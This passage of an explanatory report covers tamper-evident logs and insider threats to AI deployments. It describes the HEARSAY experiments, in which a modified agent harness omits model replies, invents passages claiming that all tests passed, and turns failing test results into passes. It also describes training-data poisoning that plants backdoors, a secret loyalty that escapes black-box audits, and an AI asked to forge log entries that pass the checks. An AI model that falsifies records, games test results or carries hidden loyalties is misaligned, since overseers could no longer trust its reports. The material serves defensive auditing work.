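Proving that a violation happened takes much less evidence than proving that none did. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm's AI agent needs a person's approval to send any external email with an attachment. The mail gateway delivers one such email and the agent's own log records sending it, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. That one email disproves the firm's claim that it followed the policy in March, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every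 such email in the gateway's log with an approval.

When the violation is a missing approval, proving it requires complete approval records. Another email in the example has no approval on file, but the approval server lost its log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao calls that email undecidable, because someone may have approved it.

The proof also assumes that suspects may leave out their acts but never invent any, but an insider who wants to blame a colleague may do so. Cho could falsely log that Ben deployed the altered text, and the chain would still verify. An entry is therefore strong evidence against Ben only if it contains something Cho couldn't make, such as Ben's signature over the release hash, or if a recorder outside Cho's control logged the same event.

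### Hash chains on deliberately false records

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these limits on AI coding agents. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and the computer and usually also writes the record of the run.

An audit of sixteen agent frameworks with public source code found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the harness itself, and the other thirteen kept no such log. An AI model made these judgements by reading the code, and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from a second company also found that none qualified. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one.

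The researchers added a hash chain to the records of a harness called aider, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a made-up model passage reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because the harness computed the hashes from whatever it wrote.

Records can also lose entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, accepts only one tool call at a time. A tool call is the model's request to run a command or edit a file. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, mostly for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected a setting in the call. A missing entry is therefore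 a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide something.

### Asking a reader to find the changes

A company might hope that an experienced investigator or an AI model would notice a false record. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records, made one careful change to each copy, and gave the originals and copies to readers separately.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
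|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from honest ones, but it missed half the changes. Gemini caught more of them but also flagged two in five honest records. The human participants were volunteers the researchers knew, so professional investigators might do better.

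Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records with the invented passage but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 faithful records.

METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had a related problem when it used AI to analyse the agents. Its chief scientist told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

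### Comparing the record with an independent one

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness. A proxy logged every message between the harness and the model, while other software logged which processes started and which files changed. They checked for items that appeared only in the independent record, which would be omissions from the harness's record, and for items that appeared only in the harness's record, which would be inventions or rewrites.

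In their cleanest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before starting 84 new runs, which used three harnesses and a model from a third company. They altered copies of 66 of the resulting records, and the comparison detected 64 of the alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions reported gaps in 15 of them, but those gaps were real because SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls.

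These weren't the 115 pairs that the readers judged, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable. On the readers' pairs, the checks detected 98 of 115 alterations, but they also had the advantage of access to the originals.

The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The independent record needed roughly as much storage as the harness's own record, but nearly three times as much in the form the researchers stored it.

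### How far this applies to human insiders

Every run was a programming task with a seven-minute limit. The falsifier was always software, either a modified harness or a program that edited finished records. No human insider took part, and nobody tried to bribe a colleague or steal an administrator's password.

The hash chain result also applies to human insiders, since it follows from how a chain works. The detection rate of 64 in 66 doesn't transfer as easily, because it depends on the harness having to send its messages through the researchers' proxy, and a human insider may have other routes. However, deployments should be easier to compare than an agent's messages, because two release hashes either match or don't.

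Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the independent record contained the sentence, not how many times. After a repair that limited such reuse, the check caught all 50 attempts in a second round. A company comparing deployment logs should likewise match each entry with a different event, so that Cho cannot use one real deployment to support two entries.

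### Placing the recorder and comparing the logs

The example company could set up the comparison as follows:

1. **List the routes.** Write down every way to change what a live server runs, including the pipeline, the file storage, remote logins, the cloud provider's control panel and emergency access. Sardianos and colleagues recommend signing and publishing such a list before the system starts, including the routes that no recorder covers. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that the company never planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.
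2. **Record where every action must pass.** For AI agents, Sardianos and colleagues choose five points, including calls to the model, calls to tools and messages to other agents. For deployments, suitable points are the storage service that supplies the files, the gateway for remote logins and the program that loads a release. The company should close any route that avoids them.
3. **Separate the administrators.** Someone other than Cho should run the recorder, and Dev shouldn't be able to grant himself access to it. The recorder should number the events on each route as they arrive, so that deleting one leaves a gap.
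4. **Compare in both directions.** Match each entry in the deployment log with one event in the independent record, using the request's identifier and the release hash. Then look for events that remain unmatched on either side.
5. **Compare the servers with the log.** Collect the hash of the release that each server is running, and check that the log contains a deployment of that release to that server.

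*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) gives a small example of comparing two records. Its system declares what it will disclose before sending it. In a test, an outside receiver captured the system's requests, and their contents matched the declarations.

A mismatch may have an innocent cause, so the company needs to investigate before accusing anyone.

| What the comparison finds | Possible innocent cause | Possible tampering |
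|---|---|---|
| An event missing from the deployment log | The log program failed | Someone bypassed the pipeline or suppressed the entry |
| An entry missing from the independent record | The deployment failed before reaching the recorder | Someone wrote a false entry |
| Matching events with different hashes | A faulty copy | Someone swapped the files on the way to the server |

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a signature shows which key signed a record but not what software was running. Each server's report should therefore come with attestation.

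*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that systems that look up hashes in a ledger of known models keep the hashes they have seen and periodically check that the ledger still contains them. If Cho deleted a deployment entry after a server had looked it up, the server would find the entry missing at its next check.

### Three servers with an unlogged release

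Suppose the company has 200 live servers, and the latest deployment entry records release 41 on all of them. The log passes verification and matches every anchor. At 03:00, 197 servers report the approved hash of release 41, but three report a hash that is not in the log.

A missed update wouldn't explain the difference, because an older release would have its own deployment entry. If the reports are genuine, the three servers are running something that the log doesn't account for. This disproves the claim that every live release went through a logged deployment, but it doesn't show who changed the servers or why. An investigator could proceed as follows:

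1. Take the three servers out of service without restarting them, and copy their disks and memory.
2. Look for the unknown hash among the company's signed manifests. If it is there, someone deployed a signed release without an entry, or the log program failed to write one. If it isn't, the servers are running files that the company never signed as a release.
3. Compare the files with the manifest of release 41. Suppose only the policy text differs, and the sentence about customers' addresses is missing.
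4. Find out when the hash changed. If the servers report every ten minutes, and the three reported the approved hash at 02:10 and the unknown one at 02:20, the change took place between those times.
5. Search the independent record for those ten minutes. A remote login to all three servers with Cho's security key would be a strong lead. If there is no such event, the change came by a route that the recorder doesn't cover, or someone has altered the recorder.

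The company should check all 200 servers. A random sample of 20 would miss all three altered servers 73 per cent of the time. If the servers share the work evenly, only 1.5 per cent of conversations reach those three, so customers' complaints might take a long time to reveal the change.

The list of servers must come from outside the deployment team, for example from the cloud provider's bill. Otherwise, Cho could start a server, leave it off the list and send customers to it. A server that doesn't report should count as a mismatch, because an insider could switch off its reports. Servers should also report whenever they load a release, to catch a change that Cho makes and undoes between regular reports.

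The company should also look for logged deployments that no server reports. If the log records a deployment of release 42 to twenty servers, but none of them reported the release's hash, the deployment failed or the entry is false.

### Routes that neither recorder covers

If a forbidden act bypasses both recorders, the two logs still agree, and Zhao's argument applies to the pair as it did to the single log. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by confining each of the 84 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection bypassed it. A company can restrict its servers in a similar way, but it is harder to rule out a bypass by someone with physical access or by an employee of the cloud provider.

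Even a recorder on the right route can miss part of a run. One of the two alterations the comparison missed changed a failed test to a passed one in the last output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so it didn't pass through the proxy.

### Recorders under one administrator

Two logs offer little more protection than one if the same person can edit both. If Dev controls the accounts for both recorders, he can remove the same event from each. Sardianos and colleagues concede that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder using only records under the same authority. Records held outside that authority can at least expose an inconsistency.

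Dai and colleagues checked their independent record against copies that the model's provider had stored. All 708 model calls from the 84 runs matched exactly. But in later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of fewer than three-quarters of the calls.

The example company could use its cloud provider's records of server starts and file copies in the same way, as long as Dev can't switch them off or shorten their retention. These outside records also protect against a chief executive who can dismiss the administrators of both recorders.

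### Accurate entries that mislead

Two logs can also agree on a false account. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to change a failing test's output into a pass before sending it to the model, and to record the same false result in its own log. The proxy accurately recorded the message the harness had sent, so the two records matched. A separate recorder, which noted whether each test process had succeeded, revealed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. It raised no alarm in 14 runs in which the harness did not alter results.

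A deployment entry can mislead even if every field is true. Suppose Ana describes release 41 as "spelling corrections", Ben approves it, and Cho deploys it through the pipeline. The release does correct some spelling, but it also deletes the sentence about customers' addresses. All the hashes match, so comparing the logs with the servers finds no problem. To find the deletion, someone has to compare the policy text in releases 40 and 41. That would show what Ben approved, but not whether he noticed the deletion. According to Zhao, no record can show what an approver understood.

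## Testing the four controls together against insider attacks

A complete and accurate log was little help against the release labelled "spelling corrections", because the weakness was in Ben's review. An insider can look for the weakest of the four controls, so the company has to test them together.

Suppose it has set up the four controls as follows. Live servers load a release only if Ben has signed its root hash, and Ben can't deploy what he has approved. Changing the list of approvers' keys requires signatures from two existing approvers. An outside auditor receives the log's head and entry count every minute, checks that each new head extends the last, and issues a receipt before any deployment takes effect. The auditor also runs the independent recorder, and every server sends that recorder an attested report of its release hash every ten minutes.

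| Case | What the controls prevent | Who detects it, and how soon | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana edits the policy text alone | The edit can't go live without Ben's signature | The pipeline, which refuses the edit at once and logs the refusal | Ben may sign without noticing the deletion |
| Cho deploys an unapproved build | A server with a working loading check refuses it | The auditor, within ten minutes, if Cho gets past that check | Altered answers until someone takes the server out of service |
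| Cho edits the log | Nothing, because he runs the log | The auditor, within about a minute, for any entry an anchor covers | The newest entries, and the original text of any entry without a second copy |
| Ana and Ben collude | Only changes that fail a test neither of them can alter | Someone who reads the new policy text, after days or months | Harm to customers before anyone reads it |
| Dev issues himself a second identity | The new account can't approve a release | Whoever compares the accounts with the payroll, within a day | Anything the account can reach without an approver's key |
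| An executive orders an exception | Only exceptions that need an outsider's approval | The auditor, at once, if staff use the emergency procedure | An order that staff carry out as an ordinary approved change |
| An approved training set contains poisoned data | Nothing | Nobody, until someone recognises the model's misbehaviour | A compromised model with valid hashes, approvals and log entries |

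The times follow from the assumed settings. They are not measurements, and they assume that somebody reads the alarms.

### Cho's unapproved build and edited log

Cho's two cases show the benefit of combining the controls. If he deploys an altered text and deletes its log entry, the server's report and the auditor's receipt, neither of which he controls, both contradict the log.

The company should measure the remaining exposure in customers as well as minutes. If its 200 servers handle 1.2 million conversations a day, three altered servers handle about 125 in ten minutes and 18,000 in a day. An attack lasting ten minutes could still leak some addresses, but far fewer than one lasting a day.

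Nothing in this arrangement stops Cho from editing the log, and trying to stop him may not be worthwhile. Keeping a write-once copy of every entry outside his control protects the company better.

### Collusion, a second identity and an executive's order

If Ana and Ben collude, every automatic check passes because the approval is genuine. Cho deploys the release in good faith, and the only evidence left is Ana's and Ben's signatures.

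The test that asks the chatbot for a customer's address a hundred times would probably expose the deleted sentence, as long as another team owns the test. It wouldn't expose a change that nobody thought to test. The company can also have someone outside Ana's and Ben's team read every sentence removed from the policy text each week. This takes a few minutes and cuts detection time from months to a week.

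Dev's second identity can't approve anything, because its key isn't on the separate list of approvers' keys. Without that list, the log could contain a valid signature from an employee who doesn't exist. Comparing accounts with the payroll every day finds the extra account. Contractors and AI agents aren't on the payroll, so each needs a named employee who is responsible for the account.

An executive's order is harder to classify, because a company's leaders are entitled to change its policy. Banerjee and Aarne observe that news organisations and social networks already enforce their owners' views through editorial rules and content moderation. They think the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. The company can require the executive to sign the request, with a reason and an expiry date, and send it to the auditor before the change takes effect. This makes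 the order visible, but the controls can't establish whether it is legitimate.

Without that signature, the log records the name of Cho, who carried out the order, but not the person who gave it. An executive who refuses to sign at least gives the staff a reason to refuse too. The staff may still obey, and the executive may end the auditor's contract. The contract should therefore require the auditor to tell the board and the largest customers if the anchors stop arriving.

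### Poisoned data in an approved training set

The last case defeats all four controls even though each one works perfectly. Suppose the company trains its next model on a million past customer conversations, and someone has added a few hundred invented ones. The invented conversations teach the model to give out addresses in a situation that rarely comes up in testing.

1. The data team finalises the training set and records its hash. The hash covers the invented conversations along with the real ones.
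2. Ben reviews the training code, the list of data files and the test results. The tests raise no concern, so he approves the run.
3. The training program produces the weights, and the build program lists their hash in the manifest.
4. Ben signs the root hash with his own security key, in good faith.
5. Cho deploys exactly that release, and the log records the deployment correctly.
6. The auditor compares the servers, the log and the anchors. They all agree.

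The model is compromised even though every hash matches, every approval is real and the log is accurate. The controls detect departures from what somebody approved, and the compromised model is what was approved. No earlier clean copy of these weights exists to compare them with. Ben could have noticed a sentence missing from the policy text, but he can't find a change spread across billions of weights by reading them.

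Reviewers reading the training data could easily miss the poison, because a very small amount can be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which 250 documents did so in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If 250 of the million conversations were poisoned, a reviewer who read a random thousand would have a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰), and would then have to recognise it. An automatic filter could read them all, but if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest conversations, the reviewers would have to find at most 250 poisoned ones among some 10,000 false alarms.

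Insiders may find the later stages of training easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet their private data for these stages less carefully than text from the internet, because they expect attackers to come from outside. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned data, even with exact information about how the poisoning worked.

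Testing the finished model may not help either. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small and medium-sized models to secretly favour one politician. Five standard techniques for questioning a model from outside never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about.

Checking the training data worked better in the same research. An AI monitor rated 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were. When poison made up 12.5 per cent of the set, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At about 3 per cent, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned. These counts are small, and even 3 per cent is 125 times the share in the example company's training set. The poisoned conversations also encouraged extreme acts, which are easier to recognise than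 a reply containing an address. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler poisoning might escape such a monitor.

The company therefore needs defences that examine content and behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne recommend several:

- **Records of origin.** The company records where each item came from and every filter or edit applied to it. For text written by an AI model, it also records which model wrote it.
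- **Two-person approval of data.** Nobody can add to a training set or change a filter alone.
- **Canary tests.** Staff plant samples that the filter ought to catch. If the samples get through, the filter is faulty or someone has tampered with it. The staff must remove any survivors before training.
- **Examination of the weights.** Researchers look inside the model for signs of a backdoor. This can find some that questioning misses, but it is expensive and can also fail.
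- **Monitoring in service.** A separate program checks the model's answers and blocks harmful ones.

Monitoring the system in service suits the example company well. A filter that blocks any address the customer hasn't supplied works whether the leak comes from poisoned data, an altered policy text or an honest mistake. The manifest should then include the filter's code and settings.

The four controls become useful again once someone discovers the poisoned file. Investigators can use its hash to identify every model trained on it, and the log records who added the file and who approved it. If the company has kept a version of the training set from before the file was added, it can retrain on that version.

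### What all four controls depend on

The table assumes that nobody controls all of the code, keys, logs and verifier. Someone who did could deploy an altered release, sign a matching manifest and approval, write a suitable log, and make the verifier accept the result. Beshane states that his logging program does not protect against this attacker. He also excludes an administrator who replaces the whole log with an older copy that is still internally valid, because only a witness outside the system would have a record of the newer log.

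A company can unintentionally give one person the power to defeat several controls. Whoever owns its main cloud account may be able to reset the log server, the key store and the build machine. The program that installs updates on staff laptops may be able to run software on every approver's computer. Similarly, a single AI model that reviews code, monitors the log and sorts the alarms could weaken three safeguards at once. Delaney and colleagues advise companies that use AI models to run security controls to assess whether those models are trustworthy.

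The company can check for this dependency by listing everyone who can change or reset the code, with separate lists for the keys, the logs and the verifier. Anyone on all four lists can defeat the controls without help. The easiest fix is usually to put the verifier and the anchors under the auditor's control.

The auditor and the servers must get the verifier and the public key by a route that Cho and Dev don't control. Beshane's verifier never accepts a key just because it is stored beside the signature.

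### Drills with unapproved releases and altered logs

The company has to stage attacks to find out whether anyone reads the mailbox that receives the alarm, because a diagram of the controls can't show this. The auditor should run the attacks because Cho and Dev are among the people under test.

Before each drill, the auditor writes down what will happen and when, and anchors a hash of the plan. The company can then tell the drill from a real attack, and an insider cannot later pass off real tampering as a drill.

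To test the controls against a planted release, the auditor adds a harmless sentence to a policy text and tries to put it on a server that serves no customers. The drill should cover every route to a live server, including emergency access and the cloud provider's control panel. The auditor records whether the server rejected the release, who received the alarm and what they did. If only Cho receives the alarm, that counts as a failure.

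For log edits, the auditor alters copies of the log and gives them to the verifier. Each alteration tests a different safeguard.

| Alteration | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| Change a field and leave the hashes alone | The chain itself |
| Change a field and recompute every later hash | The anchored heads |
| Remove the last ten entries | The anchored entry count |
| Replace the log with last week's complete copy | This week's anchors |
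| Stop the log program during a test deployment | The independent recorder |

A test that includes only the simplest edit makes the log look safer than it is. Testing the verifier also matters, because journald's verifier accepted forged entries for more than ten years before Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaw.

The company should also practise recovering a damaged log. Anchors can show which backup is genuine, but they can't restore the log. The auditor takes a backup from storage that Cho can't change, recomputes its chain and compares the result with every anchor. If the latest backup is from midnight and the damage occurred at 23:00, the anchors cover 23 hours of entries whose text isn't in any backup. Staff have to reconstruct those entries from the independent recorder and label them as reconstructed. The drill is useful for measuring how long this takes and how many entries nobody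 can recover.

Outside attackers provide a harder test. Delaney and colleagues recommend penetration tests that simulate an insider with help from a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence staff test AI companies' security and private security firms try to poison the companies' most advanced models. A small chatbot company can't arrange tests like these, but it can hire a security firm and give it an account with an ordinary employee's access.

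### Time to detection and false alarms

The company should measure time to detection from when the altered release could first affect a customer until someone understands the alarm, and measure the time until removal separately. Suppose a server's report triggers an alarm after ten minutes, the person on call reads it 45 minutes later, and removing the server takes five minutes. Reporting twice as often would save at most five minutes, but an alarm that wakes someone could save most of the 45.

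The company should report undetected drills separately. If it averages detection times over only the drills it detected, a control that misses half the attacks may look fast. Even if the company detects all of 20 independent drills, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that bound to 5 per cent takes 59 drills without a miss. Both figures assume that real attacks resemble the drills.

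The *HEARSAY* readers showed that a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask companies that use AI monitors to report both how much known bad behaviour the monitor flags and how often it raises a false alarm.

Frequent checks can produce many false alarms even when the error rate is tiny. The 200 servers send 28,800 reports a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, perhaps because a server reported during an update, the auditor gets about three false alarms a day, or roughly 1,050 a year. Staff could easily dismiss a real attack as another false alarm.

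Having the server report again a minute later would remove most of these. If the errors were unrelated, two in a row would occur about once in ten years. But a fault that affects one report often affects the next, so the improvement would be smaller. The company could also have the pipeline notify the auditor of each update, so that the auditor expects the hash to change.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

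Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention tamper evidence, hashes or signatures, although some vendors of audit software claim that EU law requires tamper-evident logs. The article's wording doesn't rule out a plain text file that an administrator can edit.

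The article requires the log to identify people only in remote biometric identification systems, where it must identify the staff who verified a match. It doesn't expressly require a record of who approved or deployed a release, although that record would help show a substantial modification.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 19*, providers, the companies that develop the systems, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for an investigation. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, the company takes nine months to discover the poisoned model, by which time it could lawfully have deleted the logs from the first three months.

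None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The example chatbot probably isn't high-risk because it answers questions about deliveries, but it probably would be if the company used it to sort job applications.

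Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter them, and calls for measures against poisoned training data where appropriate. A hash-chained log may help a provider show that it meets these duties, but the article does not require one.

### California's SB 53 and the NIST controls

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses insiders more directly. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The clause applies only to weights, so it does not cover a secret change to a policy text.

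Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for these plans, although developers must follow what they publish. They describe New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An unauthorised change to the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers might never report a backdoor under that heading if it was found before it hurt anyone.

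The most specific requirements come from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. Federal agencies must use it, but it is voluntary for most private companies unless a contract requires it. NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which are sets of controls chosen according to how much harm a failure would cause.

| Control | What it asks for | In the example company | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
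| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and alert staff to any | Anchors, and a second copy outside Cho's control | All |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Strong evidence that a particular person or process took an action | Ben's signature over the root hash | High only |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define, approve and enforce who may change the system | The division between Ana, Ben and Cho | All |
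| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Use tools that detect unauthorised changes, and respond to what they find | The manifest and the hash checks | Moderate and high |

Several of the safeguards that matter most against insiders are optional enhancements to the controls. Only the high baseline requires cryptographic protection of logs, and no baseline requires two people to carry out a system change or delete audit records. A company can therefore truthfully claim to meet the high baseline without these two-person rules, so a customer should ask which enhancements it has adopted.

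### What AI developers disclose

AI developers have published little about their defences against their own staff. In the most candid statement that Delaney and colleagues cite, from a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of ASL-3, the security standard it was applying, because defending against them required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give the example of employees who work with a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's defences may therefore not stop the kind of attack that Banerjee and Aarne fear most, though the admission doesn't mean that any engineer there could change a model unnoticed.

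OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) acknowledges that safeguards must withstand malicious people both inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) describes measures for internal systems that might undermine human control, but these measures concern the behaviour of models more than that of employees. The passages that Delaney and colleagues cite from the two frameworks state aims and report no test results.

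Anthropic has reported more about testing its defences against AI insiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, it deliberately trained misaligned models, including saboteurs, to check whether its monitoring would detect them. This is similar to planting an unapproved release to see whether the controls catch it.

Accidents at Anthropic are also relevant to the approval of training runs. Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which the company mistakenly trained Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Monitors check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and training on it may make it less reliable. Nobody alleges that the mistakes were deliberate, but they suggest that an insider's change to training might also reach several models.

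Google's account of its deployment checks and the accountants' report on Apple's Private Cloud Compute are more detailed, but both concern systems built mainly to protect users' data.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators the details of insider defences in a confidential annex, because a public list of monitoring methods would help insiders avoid detection. They want the annex to state how many people have each kind of access, including access to the weights and to versions without safety filters. A developer could still publish how many drills it ran, how many it failed to detect, how long detection took, and whether anyone outside the company holds its log anchors.
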